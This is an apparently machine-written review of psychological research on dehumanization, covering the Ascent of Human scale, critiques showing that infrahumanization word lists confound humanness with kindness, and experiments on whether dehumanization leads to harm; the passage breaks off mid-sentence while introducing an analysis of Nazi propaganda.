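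Some people apparently refuse to describe even a hated enemy as less evolved, which suggests that they take the Ascent scale seriously and don't use it only as an insult. Americans gave ISIS members very low ratings, but the gap between Americans and ISIS was 37 points on the Ascent scale, compared with 69 on a thermometer scale, which asks how warmly people feel towards a group from 0 to 100. At least a quarter of participants placed ISIS members no lower than Americans on the Ascent scale, at a time when ISIS was beheading Western hostages.

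### Do the instructions produce the answers?

The standard instructions come close to prompting respondents to call someone an animal, so Kteily and colleagues also tested the picture without them. A separate group of 96 Americans gave Muslims an average of 77.5, compared with 77.6 in the first study. Another 437 rated ISIS without instructions, and the result was also close to that of the standard version.

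Johnson (2023) tested the scale's wording in a doctoral thesis, *Methodological and Theoretical Investigations of the Ascent of Human Scale*. In a single experiment, 84 Canadians each received the usual instructions, a version with no mention of evolution, or a version stating that psychologists use the scale to measure dehumanization. The version made no significant difference to how participants rated any of six groups, including Arabs and Muslims.

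This eases the worry that people give low ratings only because they haven't realized what the ratings imply. But the experiment had only about 28 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also can't show whether people took the scale literally or metaphorically, because all three versions kept the picture, which conveys evolution without words. Johnson also cites a larger study by Izydorczak, Grzyb and Dolinski, who found that ratings did not depend on where the slider started, whether groups appeared singly or together, or whether the scale came before or after other questions.

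Ratings can depend on which other groups are on the list. In two further experiments, Johnson varied how much one outgroup stood out from the others. The more it stood out, the lower participants rated it, but only when their own group was missing from the list. People seem to use their own group as a reference point when it is listed.

### Separating dehumanization from dislike in the brain

Ascent ratings and thermometer ratings of the same groups usually correlate at 0.5 to 0.6, but Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues argue that the two measure different things. People are fond of small children and dogs without thinking they have full human minds, and they can detest an arrogant colleague they consider brilliant. In some Eastern European countries, people who dislike Germans still rate them at least as evolved as themselves.

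The 24 Boston adults made their ratings in a brain scanner so that the researchers could test whether the two judgments involve different brain activity. They rated ten groups: Americans, Europeans, surgeons, Muslims, Roma, homeless people, toddlers, robots, puppies and rats. On four picture scales, they rated how human each group was, how much they liked it, how similar it was to them and how varied its members were. The researchers then looked for parts of the brain where activity rose or fell with the ratings.

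Activity in the left inferior frontal cortex, a region at the left front of the brain, was higher the less human a participant rated the group. This link appeared only during humanness judgments and was stronger than the link with dislike. Activity in the posterior cingulate cortex tracked liking, and only during liking judgments. Bruneau and colleagues take this double dissociation, in which each of the two judgments is tied to its own region, as evidence that blatant dehumanization is more than strong dislike.

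The animals may account for much of this result. Participants gave puppies 6.4 out of 20 for humanness and 15.5 for liking, a higher liking score than any human group received. Including puppies was bound to make the two scales diverge, because calling a puppy non-human is plainly different from disliking it. Among the six groups of adults, the two scales gave nearly the same order. Americans and surgeons swapped first and second place, while Europeans came third, Muslims fourth, homeless people fifth and Roma last on both.

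The study could separate dehumanizing people from disliking them only if the frontal region responded differently to high-status and low-status groups. It responded more to the low-status groups, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.074). Activity in the precuneus did differ between high-status and low-status groups, but its link with humanness ratings was not reliably stronger than its link with dislike. The study shows that people can judge humanness and liking separately, but it is less certain that they do so when rating Muslims or the Roma.

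The scans may also help explain Harris and Fiske's finding that photographs of homeless people and drug users produced a weak response in the medial prefrontal cortex. In the 2018 study, activity in a nearby area correlated with ratings of similarity to oneself, though only by a lenient statistical standard, and not with ratings of humanness. The response in Harris and Fiske's study may therefore have been weak because the students saw the people in the photographs as unlike themselves.

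### What prediction beyond prejudice shows

Kteily and colleagues conclude that Ascent scores measure more than negative feelings, because the scores usually predicted hostile attitudes even after the researchers controlled for prejudice. The argument is sound only if the control captures all of the relevant dislike. In several of the studies, the control was a single feeling-thermometer question about each group, which measures dislike imperfectly.

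An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that the Ascent scale measures nothing except dislike. Dislike correlates at 0.6 with support for torture, and the thermometer and the Ascent scale each correlate at 0.75 with dislike, with unrelated errors. The two scales will then correlate with each other at 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, which is about what researchers find. Each will correlate with support for torture at 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. In a regression that includes both, the coefficient for the Ascent scale will be

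0.45 ÷ (1 + 0.56) = 0.29

Even if the Ascent scale measured only prejudice, it would still appear to predict support for torture beyond what a prejudice questionnaire predicts, because two imperfect measures of dislike are better than one. Some of the studies reduced this problem by using longer prejudice questionnaires, and in one of those studies the Ascent scale no longer predicted support for torture and similar policies.

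A willingness to give offensive answers could also explain part of the link. People must be somewhat willing to offend to place Arabs near the ape, and more so to agree that all Muslims should be wiped out. Those with fewer inhibitions will do both more often, even if neither opinion leads to the other. The desire for revenge could also come first, since people who already want revenge may find it easier to justify if they see the targets as less than human, as Bandura's theory would predict.

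The regressions show that the Ascent scale usually predicts which respondents favour torture or discrimination better than the subtle measures do, and often better than a feeling thermometer alone. Johnson describes a study in which Hungarian teachers who rated the Roma lower were less willing to recommend a high-achieving Roma pupil for an advanced class. But in another study Johnson describes, participants in the United States, Britain and India rated obese people lower than other people, and these ratings did not predict whether they would donate to a charity for obese people.

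### Other blatant measures

The ISIS study included two alternatives to the picture. In a word-matching task designed by Tendayi Viki and colleagues, participants match words like "creature" or "citizen" first with names such as Abdullah and Fatima, then with names such as Colin and Erika. The score is the difference between the numbers of animal words matched with the two sets of names. In a questionnaire based on work by Brock Bastian and colleagues, participants answer directly whether a group is "lacking self-restraint, like animals" or "mechanical and cold, like robots".

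Ascent scores correlated at 0.25 with the word task, 0.45 with the animal items and 0.39 with the machine items. When the researchers analysed all the measures together, the word task predicted five of the six outcomes and was slightly better than the Ascent scale at predicting support for surveillance rather than schools. The machine items added nothing to the predictions, possibly because Americans saw ISIS as savage rather than robotic, so this result doesn't show that open comparisons with machines are unimportant. The Ascent picture has no figure for a cold or mechanical person, and Kteily and colleagues suggest designing a separate picture with one.

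Researchers have also adapted the scale to ask people where they think another group would place them. According to Johnson, Muslims in the United States who felt more dehumanized by other Americans were less willing to report suspected terrorism to the police. Hui and Kung's study of bullying in Hong Kong showed that open ratings also work with children.

All of these methods miss people who hold a dehumanizing view but won't express it. Johnson describes an experiment by Petsko and colleagues in which American conservatives rated Arabs lower on the Ascent scale than liberals did. Participants also looked at many pairs of blurred faces and chose the face in each pair that looked more Arab. The researchers combined the chosen faces into average images and asked other people how human they looked. The images from liberals looked no more human than those from conservatives. The liberals may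 have been concealing their opinion of Arabs, or they may have absorbed a picture of Arabs that they sincerely rejected.

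## Do the indirect measures show denied humanness or only dislike?

Lists of emotions and traits can detect dehumanization in people who would not openly call a group less human, but the results depend on which words the researcher includes. Harriet Over and Florence Enock, psychologists at the University of York, argue that the lists of human emotions and traits are full of attractive words, such as "compassion" and "civility", and have too few antisocial ones, such as "spite" and "dishonesty". Antisocial qualities can be just as human, since few people would describe an animal such as a dog as corrupt. If Over and Enock are right, respondents who simply like their own group better will seem to be denying the other group's humanness.

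### How liking can look like humanness

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that respondents rate how strongly two groups feel various emotions, all of which everyone considers uniquely human. Some of the emotions are prosocial, meaning that they suggest a kind person, and others are antisocial, meaning that they suggest an unkind one. Respondents like their own group a little better, so they give it 5 for each prosocial emotion and 3 for each antisocial one. They give the outgroup 4 for both. The averages then depend on the list:

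| Emotions on the list | Ingroup | Outgroup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three prosocial, one antisocial | (5 + 5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 4 = 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Two prosocial, two antisocial | (5 + 5 + 3 + 3) ÷ 4 = 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

A researcher who used the uneven list would conclude that respondents deny the outgroup human emotions, although they only think it less kind.

Primary emotions can make the error larger, because the infrahumanization score subtracts the gap in primary emotions from the gap in secondary ones. Suppose three of the four primary emotions are antisocial, such as anger and rage. The same respondents would then average 3.5 on these four emotions for the ingroup and 4.0 for the outgroup, and the score would be 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0.

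A balanced list can still detect real denial. If respondents also rated the outgroup half a point lower on every human emotion, the balanced list would show 4.0 against 3.5.

### Guilt is unpleasant but not unkind

Leyens's team knew that a preference for the ingroup could explain their results, and wrote that the effect "would lose its interest and originality" if it did. They included unpleasant secondary emotions as a safeguard, but this works only if unpleasant emotions also reflect badly on the people who feel them. In *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) asked 60 people to rate 54 emotion words from 0 to 100 on how uniquely human each emotion is, how pleasant it is to feel, and how kind someone who regularly feels it is likely to be.

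| Emotion | Uniquely human | Pleasant | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remorse | 75.6 | 33.5 | 52.5 |
| Guilt | 70.5 | 24.9 | 53.0 |
| Contempt | 76.9 | 31.1 | 33.8 |
| Arrogance | 79.9 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Anger | 57.2 | 17.8 | 22.7 |

Guilt and arrogance are about equally unpleasant, but raters thought an arrogant person is much less kind than one who feels guilt. They put guilt only near the middle of the kindness scale. Guilt can still benefit others, since it prompts people to make amends, and observers think better of wrongdoers who show it.

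A reviewer objected that pleasant emotions are usually also kind ones, so controlling for one quality more or less controls for the other. Enock and colleagues reply that height and weight are also correlated but are different things. Their reply is sound, but a better one is that the general pattern doesn't matter much here. Infrahumanization researchers used only a handful of words, and two of them, guilt and remorse, name emotions that are unpleasant but kind.

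### Traits of opponents, immigrants and criminals

Haslam's model faces the same objection, because most of the traits that summarize his two senses of humanness are compliments. In *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) first asked 30 people how far each of 60 traits applies to humans rather than to other species, robots or angels. Scores ran from −50 to +50, with +50 meaning that a trait applies only to humans. In the comparison with other species, "corrupt" scored 39.0 and "cultured" 38.3. In the comparison with robots, "jealous" scored 40.6 and "generous" 38.4. Nearly all the traits that separated humans from angels were bad, led by "selfish". Enock and colleagues suggest that Haslam found two senses of humanness because he asked two questions, and that other comparisons would produce more.

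They then ran seven experiments with 130 people each. In the first three, British participants rated Leave and Remain supporters shortly before the December 2019 general election. One list contained ten desirable and ten undesirable traits that the earlier raters had judged equally human compared with other species. Participants gave their own side more of the desirable traits and their opponents more of the undesirable ones, and the two sides' overall averages did not differ significantly. A similar list based on comparison with robots gave the same result.

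On the 20 traits that separate humans from angels, opponents averaged 44.3 out of 100 and the participants' own side averaged 18.4. If these traits measured humanness, the scores would mean that participants thought their opponents far more human than their own side.

The other four experiments looked at how right-wing Leave voters rated immigrants and how participants rated people with criminal convictions. These experiments added traits that humans share with animals or robots. Participants again gave the outgroup less of the desirable traits and more of the undesirable ones, whether or not the traits were uniquely human. The only exception was that participants didn't attribute significantly more undesirable robot-like traits, such as "inflexible", to immigrants.

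Some of these results leave room for a small denial of humanness. When the researchers combined the two experiments on animal comparisons, participants rated the ingroup higher overall on both uniquely human traits (p < 0.001) and shared ones (p = 0.028). The gap differed significantly between the two kinds of trait and was apparently wider for the human ones. Enock and colleagues say that this does not fit Haslam's model, which predicts no gap for shared traits. But the infrahumanization score subtracts the gap in shared qualities as a baseline, so by that standard a wider gap for human traits is evidence of denied humanness. The wider gap could also arise if participants withheld good human traits more readily than they assigned bad ones. In any case the effect was small, with a partial eta squared (the usual measure of effect size) of 0.04, compared with 0.33 for the tendency to give good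 traits to the ingroup and bad ones to the outgroup.

### Thirteen experiments on emotions

Enock, Tipper and Over tested infrahumanization theory itself in 13 preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and analyses in advance. Each experiment had 130 participants, for a total of 1,690, and together they covered seven pairs of groups. The first six used the usual kind of list, in which the pleasant human emotions were nostalgia, optimism, humility and hope, and the unpleasant ones were disillusion, regret, melancholy and remorse.

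The next six experiments used the same outgroups with new participants. The researchers kept the four pleasant human emotions but replaced the unpleasant ones with arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn. Earlier raters had judged the two unpleasant sets about equally human (77 and 78 out of 100) and about equally unpleasant to feel (29 and 28 on the pleasantness scale). The main difference was that they rated the replacements less kind (27 compared with 48). The table shows the ingroup's average rating minus the outgroup's, for the human emotions only. A negative number means participants attributed more of the emotion to the outgroup.

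| Outgroup | Usual list: pleasant | Usual list: unpleasant | New list: prosocial | New list: antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims (rated by Christians) | 8.7 | 4.4 | 5.9 | −7.6 |
| People with criminal convictions | 16.4 | −5.1 | 18.8 | −9.9 |
| Child molesters | 32.6 | 12.1 | 27.4 | −10.4 |
| Opponents of vaccination | 15.6 | −9.2 | 14.9 | −17.0 |
| People ignoring Covid distancing rules | 21.6 | 11.7 | 22.8 | −31.2 |
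| Climate change deniers | 8.0 | 19.4 | 7.2 | −17.0 |
| An invented group | not tested | not tested | 7.1 | −5.4 |

With the usual list, participants attributed less of both pleasant and unpleasant human emotions to four of the six outgroups. Leyens's team had taken this pattern as evidence against simple dislike. With the new list, participants attributed more of the antisocial human emotions to every outgroup.

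The last row comes from the thirteenth experiment. Participants estimated the number of dots in pictures, and the researchers then told them they were "object-estimators" or "spatial-estimators", regardless of their answers. Participants had no stereotypes of these groups and no history of conflict with them, yet they saw their own group as more prosocial and less antisocial.

Dislike is not the only explanation for the other rows. The researchers collected the data in April 2020, and participants thought that people who followed the distancing rules felt much more fear, loneliness, sadness and nervousness than people who ignored them (73.2 compared with 35.1). They may well have been right. The researchers acknowledge that stereotypes also matter. For example, they doubt that people would attribute contempt or schadenfreude to the homeless, because these emotions imply status, and suggest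 bitterness or envy instead. "Schadenfreude" was also a poor choice because fewer than three quarters of participants in a later study by Over and others knew the word.

The experiments used only open questions about emotions, so they did not repeat the reaction-time tests. But the word list in the negative version of Paladino and colleagues' test has the same imbalance, because it set guilt, remorse and shame against rage and cruelty, which people rate among the least kind of all emotions.

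### Willingness to help

If the lists mix humanness with kindness, findings that rely on them may have another explanation. After Hurricane Katrina, participants who credited a mother from another group with more secondary emotions were more likely to say they would volunteer. They may have wanted to help her because they thought of her as human or as a decent person. Enock and Over (2022), in *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, tried to separate the two explanations.

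In each of their first two studies, 200 right-wing British Christians rated the emotions of either Christians or Muslims, then said how likely they would be to donate to a food bank run by a church or a mosque, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first study used emotions from earlier research, and the second balanced the human and shared emotions for kindness. The coefficients give the change in willingness to help, in points, for each extra point of emotion rating, allowing for whether participants rated Christians or Muslims.

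| Study | Emotions | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| First | Human, pleasant: admiration, compassion, empathy | 0.68 |
| First | Human, unpleasant: remorse, grief, guilt | 0.61 |
| First | Shared, pleasant: lust, surprise, desire | 0.28 |
| First | Shared, unpleasant: rage, anger, panic | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Second | Human, prosocial: admiration, humility, optimism | 0.54 |
| Second | Human, antisocial: contempt, envy, resentment | −0.55 |
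| Second | Shared, prosocial: contentment, joy, tenderness | 0.62 |
| Second | Shared, antisocial: anger, frustration, irritation | −0.38 |

The first study seems to support infrahumanization theory, because uniquely human emotions predicted helping much better than emotions shared with animals did. But the uniquely human emotions on its list included compassion and the shared ones included lust, so the two groups may also have differed in how prosocial they were. In the second study, participants were more willing to help people they credited with prosocial emotions, whether or not those emotions were uniquely human. They were less willing to help people they credited with antisocial emotions, though this link was clear only when they rated Muslims.

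The other two studies, with 130 people each, were experiments. Participants read e-mails asking for small favours, whose sender expressed one of the four kinds of emotion from the second study. They were much more willing to help senders who expressed prosocial emotions (an average of 61.1) than those who expressed antisocial ones (33.5). Whether the emotions were uniquely human made no significant difference (45.7 for uniquely human emotions and 48.8 for shared ones).

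The last study used Christian and Muslim senders and found the same pattern. Participants were less willing to help Muslims overall, but expressing human emotions did not reduce help for Muslim senders more than for Christian ones. In Vaes and Paladino's experiments, by contrast, secondary emotions helped insiders but not outsiders. Enock and Over measured only what people said they would do, and three of their four samples came from one religious and political group.

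### How much earlier research has this problem

A confound is a second difference that accompanies the one a researcher means to study, so that either could explain the result. To find out how common this one is, Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, collected the word lists from 152 infrahumanization studies in 84 papers. They had 600 people rate 250 emotion words. One group of 200 rated how uniquely human each emotion is, another 200 rated how pleasant it is, and the other 200 rated how kind a person who regularly feels it is likely to be.

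In 151 of the 152 studies, raters found the secondary emotions more human than the primary ones, as the researchers had intended. But in 121 studies, or 80 percent, they also found the secondary emotions kinder. Among the ten most cited papers, this was true of 21 of the 22 studies. These include the founding experiments by Leyens's team, the e-mail experiments and the Katrina study. The two Katrina lists were equally negative, but the secondary emotions included grief and remorse, while the primary ones included anger and rage.

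The 80 percent figure needs some qualification. Bunce and colleagues counted a study if its secondary emotions were kinder only among the pleasant words or only among the unpleasant ones, and with 200 raters even a small difference can be statistically significant. On average, the difference in kindness (0.65 standard deviations) was less than half the difference in humanness (1.58). The raters also judged English words, whereas many of the studies used French, Spanish or Italian. In another 25 studies the primary emotions were kinder, so a preference for the ingroup would have worked against finding infrahumanization. If those studies found it anyway, that would be strong evidence for the theory, but Bunce and colleagues did not examine whether they did.

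They tested whether the choice of list changes the result. They asked 140 right-wing British Christians to rate the emotions of Christians and Muslims on the most uneven list in the literature and on the best matched one. On the uneven list, participants rated Christians 9.59 points higher than Muslims on secondary emotions and 0.71 points higher on primary ones, a difference, or infrahumanization score, of 8.88. On the matched list the gaps were 4.62 and 4.25, and the score of 0.37 was not significantly different from zero. This is the most direct evidence that the confound can produce the effect, though it comes from one pair of groups and the two most extreme lists.

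Across all 250 words, the more human emotions were slightly less kind (a correlation of −0.13), although the researchers had deliberately added antisocial words. The imbalance in earlier studies therefore seems to come from the words their researchers chose rather than from a general belief that human emotions are kind.

Some studies avoid the problem by treating humanness as a continuous scale instead of sorting emotions into two classes. Bunce and colleagues exempt four of them from their criticism, including Bain and colleagues' study of Australians and Chinese people and Castano and Giner-Sorolla's work on past atrocities. Another of the four is a 2023 paper by Vaes, who argues there that far more studies have found dehumanization beyond prejudice than Enock and colleagues admit.

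### The reply from dehumanization researchers

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) gave the main theoretical answer to Over in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, shortly before Enock and colleagues published their experiments. They accuse Over of attacking a straw man. They say psychological theories treat dehumanization as seeing certain people as less human by degree, never as believing that they are literally not human. An outgroup can therefore have some human qualities that the ingroup lacks and still seem less human on average.

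They also deny that antisocial traits belong in a measure of humanness. Most personality words apply mainly to humans, so a word qualifies only if it indicates humanness more than other personality words do. Calling someone spiteful or disloyal mainly passes judgment on that person. If researchers added such words, they would mix dehumanization with the dislike they are trying to separate it from, and could no longer study how the two are related. For the same reason, according to the reply, researchers chose words whose humanness was unrelated to how positive they were.

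Another argument is that how human a trait seems depends on who has it. In an earlier study by Paladino and Vaes, participants rated traits such as courage and irrationality as more human if they believed the trait was typical of their own group. So respondents who call an outgroup arrogant may not see its arrogance as a human quality, even if other people have rated arrogance as one. Vaes and colleagues add that people who feel dehumanized react in ways that go beyond feeling disliked.

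If dehumanization is a matter of degree, some of the York findings are easy to explain. People can attribute contempt or corruption to outgroups because the theory never said that outgroups are seen as having no human qualities. The list of traits that separate humans from angels is also weak evidence against Haslam's theory, which is about animals and machines. But the theory still predicts that people attribute less humanness to outgroups on average. On the new list, participants attributed at least as much human emotion to Muslims, opponents of vaccination, people who ignored distancing rules and climate change deniers as to the ingroup. They attributed less to child molesters, but the gap was even wider for the emotions that humans share with animals.

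The argument about antisocial words is right about some of them. When raters compared humans with other species, "deceptive" scored only 13.6 and "aggressive" only 3.8. But "arrogant" (32.4) scored as high as "civilised" (31.3), and "spiteful" (25.7) nearly as high as "refined" (27.0), so both antisocial words meet the reply's requirement that a trait be more human than most. If "stingy" is unsuitable because it passes judgment, so is "generous". Researchers can't remove only the unfavourable words and expect the rest to measure humanness rather than approval.

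The reply is stronger for the mechanistic form of dehumanization. Haslam asked people whether a trait is an aspect of human nature, whereas Enock and colleagues asked how far it applies to humans rather than robots. Haslam and colleagues found that people answer the two questions similarly, but a trait could still be rated high on one and low on the other.

Defenders of the theory could explain almost any result by saying that a human trait seems less human when an outgroup has it. Unless researchers test this claim, it mainly makes the theory harder to refute. They could test it by asking the same respondents to rate the humanness of contempt when Christians feel it and when Muslims do.

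The reply is weakest against the experiments that varied kindness and little else. Regret and contempt are about equally human and unpleasant, yet replacing words like "regret" with words like "contempt" reversed the result for four of the six outgroups. In the helping study, two sets of human emotions predicted opposite intentions. A theory in which humanness itself makes the difference predicted neither finding.

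Over and Enock's account must also explain why participants in all 20 of the 2021 experiments rated the outgroup lower on the Ascent scale. These ratings could also express dislike, though researchers separately dispute whether they predict anything beyond it. Participants rated the invented group slightly but significantly less evolved than their own. They knew only that its members estimated dots differently, so the most likely reason is a mild preference for their own side.

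### Two studies of children in Hong Kong

Different measures can also give different results for the same outgroup. In Hui and Kung's 2025 study, children aged 9 to 12 rated classmates who did not conform to gender norms as less human on a picture scale and mentioned fewer mental states when describing them. But in *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation*, Hui and Kung (2026) found that 235 children of the same ages attributed secondary emotions, uniquely human traits and human nature traits equally to similar imaginary classmates who conformed and to those who did not.

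The sample was large enough to detect a small effect, so chance is not an obvious explanation. In the earlier study, the children judged humanness directly on a picture scale, with no word list to balance. They also described a classmate freely, so they could leave out his thoughts and feelings. In the later study, they rated him on each listed emotion and trait, so they had to consider whether he had it. A child who seldom thinks about a classmate's feelings may still agree, when asked, that he feels remorse.

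The 2026 study also balanced its emotions for kindness and its traits for desirability. If the children only thought less of these classmates, they could give them fewer good qualities and more bad ones, and the averages would be equal. Hui and Kung note that earlier studies of children often used more prosocial secondary emotions or mostly positive human traits, and that many had samples of about 100 or fewer. In one Dutch study with both good and bad human traits, children gave non-friends fewer of the good ones and more of the bad ones, as adults did in the York experiments.

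Hui and Kung suggest that the balanced lists may have removed a false effect, or that these children may dehumanize in some ways and not in others. They cite a study that found such a mixed pattern. Its participants openly rated people with physical disabilities as less human and credited them with fewer mental states and human traits, but not with fewer human emotions. To choose between the two interpretations for gender-nonconforming classmates, researchers would have to give the same children the picture scale, a balanced list and an older, uneven list. If only the uneven list showed a gap in human emotions, the York criticism would explain the gap. If neither list did, the children's low ratings on the picture scale would have to come from something other than a belief about emotions.

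## Does seeing people as less human lead to harming them?

Kelman and Bandura thought that dehumanization makes cruelty easier, and much of the interest in measuring it comes from that claim. People who openly rate a group as less human tend to support torturing or bombing its members, but at least four explanations fit this correlation. Dehumanization may cause harm by removing a restraint. It may excuse harm afterwards, when people who have hurt someone decide he was barely human. It may merely accompany harm, because people who hate a group both insult it and attack it. Or it may matter only for some kinds of harm. For example, a factory owner who profits from dangerous work might have to overlook the workers' feelings, while a man avenging his brother would not have to overlook his victim's.

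More than one of these can be true. They are hard to tell apart with surveys, but easier with experiments. If a researcher makes a victim seem less human and people then hurt him more, dehumanization has probably caused harm. If people hurt someone first and then see him as less human, the harm has affected how they see him. It is hard to change how human the victim seems without also changing how much people like him.

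### The shock experiment and its successors

Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson ran the best-known experiment on this question in 1975. Students supervised a group who were supposedly making decisions in another room, and punished bad decisions with electric shocks, choosing from ten levels of strength. Nobody actually received the shocks. Before they began, some students overheard the group described as perceptive and understanding, some overheard it called a "rotten, animalistic bunch", and the rest heard no description. The researchers also led some students to believe that they alone set the shock, and others that it would be an average of several supervisors' choices.

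Students gave the strongest shocks to the group described in dehumanizing terms and the weakest to the group described in flattering terms. Sharing responsibility also made students harsher, but the description had a larger effect. Students who had heard the dehumanizing remark escalated the shocks most when punishment was failing to improve the group's decisions, and they were more willing to justify what they had done.

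Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) object in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* that Bandura's team did not account for dislike. A "rotten" group sounds unpleasant whether or not it is also called animalistic, and "perceptive" is a compliment. The students may also have taken the remark as a hint that the experimenters would not mind harsh treatment. A comparison group described as rotten and dishonest would have helped, because it would have been just as unlikeable without being likened to animals.

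Later experiments have similar problems. *Denying Humanness to Others* reports two in which playing violent video games increased both dehumanization and aggressive behaviour. It attributes the aggression to players seeing their victims as less human, but the games could have had the two effects separately, for instance by making players angry. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* attributes the effect of dehumanizing language instead to the slurs lowering people's opinion of the target's character.

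Researchers are also reluctant to teach people to dehumanize a real group, so Landry, Ghezae and colleagues tried to reduce existing dehumanization instead. In an experiment with 753 Americans, 341 read a news article and watched a video about Russian soldiers in Ukraine who had disobeyed orders or expressed guilt. The other 412 saw neither. Those who saw the material rated Russian soldiers 0.48 standard deviations more human and were 0.40 standard deviations less supportive of war crimes against them, such as executing prisoners.

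The material also reduced every kind of dislike the researchers measured, so they used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each change. The total effect on support for war crimes was −0.33, and −0.24 of it passed through dehumanization, more than through any form of dislike. The experiment shows that the article and video reduced support for war crimes, but it is less certain that they did so by making the soldiers seem more human. Participants also learned that some of the soldiers had refused to attack, which is a good reason to think those soldiers don't deserve execution. Mediation analysis cannot rule out that this information separately changed how human the soldiers seemed and how much participants supported war crimes.

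The same researchers combined 120 studies with 128,022 participants. Open dehumanization correlated with support for violence at 0.35, compared with 0.16 for dislike, and dislike no longer predicted support for violence once the analysis included dehumanization. But most of the studies had measured dislike only as a general feeling such as coldness, which correlated with support for violence at 0.09. Intense emotions such as anger and hatred correlated at 0.25. The researchers then surveyed 3,773 people, including Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians, and measured hatred, anger, contempt and disgust along with general dislike. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence in all seven samples. This makes it less likely that underlying hostility explains the whole correlation, but it doesn't show whether dehumanization or support for violence came first.

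### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

If dehumanization leads to harm by removing a restraint, it should have less effect on people who already feel no restraint because they think the victim deserves to suffer. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested this idea in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. Instrumental violence is harming someone to get something else, and moral violence is harming someone because he seems to deserve it. They argue that dehumanizing a victim would not help people who want to punish him, because they need him to be capable of guilt, feel pain and understand why he is suffering.

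The researchers measured dehumanization by asking how capable someone was of making plans, feeling pain, and feeling emotions such as love and hatred. All five of their studies used Americans recruited online. In a survey of 187 people, those who attributed less mind to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39). The amount of mind people attributed to murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to approval of killing them (−0.01). However, half of the items behind the first correlation were about animals, and attributing little mind to an animal does not dehumanize a person.

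Another survey, of 101 people, covered only drone strikes. Some participants considered strikes that kill ISIS terrorists, which people in a pilot study had seen as mainly moral violence. Others considered strikes that kill Iraqi civilians as a side effect, which the pilot participants had seen as mainly instrumental. Participants who attributed less mind to the civilians approved of the strikes more (−0.34). The amount of mind they attributed to the terrorists was not significantly related to approval (0.11).

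The other three studies were experiments. In one, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read that he was John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Others read only that he was a man. In the remaining two, participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or to punish him for being evil and enjoying other people's suffering. They then rated his mental capacities, as did control groups who had imagined the same stranger without harming him.

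| Participants | What changed | Harm for money | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 363 | Willingness to break the thumb of "John", then of "a man" (1–7) | 3.90 → 4.64 | 4.13 → 4.04 (not significant) |
| 352 | Mind attributed to a stranger without, then with, imagined harm (1–5) | 4.46 → 3.91 | 3.78 → 3.98 (not significant) |
| 362 | The same, with a sleeping stranger (1–5) | 2.85 → 2.99 (not significant) | 2.98 → 3.60 |

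The thumb experiment tests whether dehumanization causes harm. Participants were more willing to hurt the nameless man for money, by about a third of a standard deviation, and no more willing to punish him. This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because the difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.086). If the true difference is as large as the observed one, a study would need about 950 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Also, calling someone "a man" doesn't describe him as less than human. People may just find it easier to hurt a stranger they know nothing about.

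The pinprick experiments test whether harm leads to dehumanization, and their results are clearer. Participants who imagined hurting a stranger for money saw less mind in him, as one would expect if they were excusing themselves. Those who imagined punishing him did not, and they attributed more mind to him if he was asleep. They may have pictured him waking up, since he would have to be awake to learn from the punishment.

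Participants in the control groups, who imagined no harm, gave the ordinary stranger 4.46 and the evil one 3.78, so people seem to see less mind in someone they think is evil. Believing he is evil also gives them a reason to punish him, so dehumanization and punishment could occur together without either causing the other. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found a related pattern in three studies about criminal offenders. The more disgust, anger and contempt participants felt, the more they dehumanized the offender, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.37.

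Research on sentencing also suggests that disapproval explains much of the link between seeing people as less human and harming them. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports six preregistered studies. They reproduced an earlier finding that people who attribute fewer human traits to criminals favour harsher punishment. But the undesirability of the traits people attributed to criminals, rather than how human those traits were, predicted the punishment they favoured.

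The claim about instrumental violence also needs more evidence. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* describes an experiment that encouraged people to see more feeling in animals. The analysis found an indirect link between this encouragement and weaker intentions to harm animals for human benefit, but the overall effect on those intentions was not clearly different from zero.

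Rai and colleagues measured dehumanization differently from Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, whose findings appear to contradict theirs. Rai's team asked whether victims can think and feel. Landry's team asked how human people are, and found that dehumanization predicts support for executing captured soldiers in revenge, a clear case of moral violence. Someone can credit an enemy soldier with a full mind and still rate him low on the Ascent scale, for example by seeing him as a monster who knows exactly what he is doing. Landry's team suggests that this kind of dehumanization may motivate violence directly, by making the enemy seem incurably wicked or a permanent threat.

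### Words for thought and feeling in Nazi propaganda

None of these experiments involves killing. In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for signs of dehumanization before and during the Holocaust. They took passages about Jews from English translations of Nazi propaganda in an online archive. The passages totaled 57,011 words and came from 140 items published between November 1927 and April 1945. The researchers used a computer program to count words for agency, such as "plan" and "think", and words for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy".

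The researchers dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces moved from more limited shootings to the indiscriminate murder of Jewish civilians. If denying people's minds helps to bring about mass killing, they reasoned, mental-state words should become rarer before that date. They tested this with the equation

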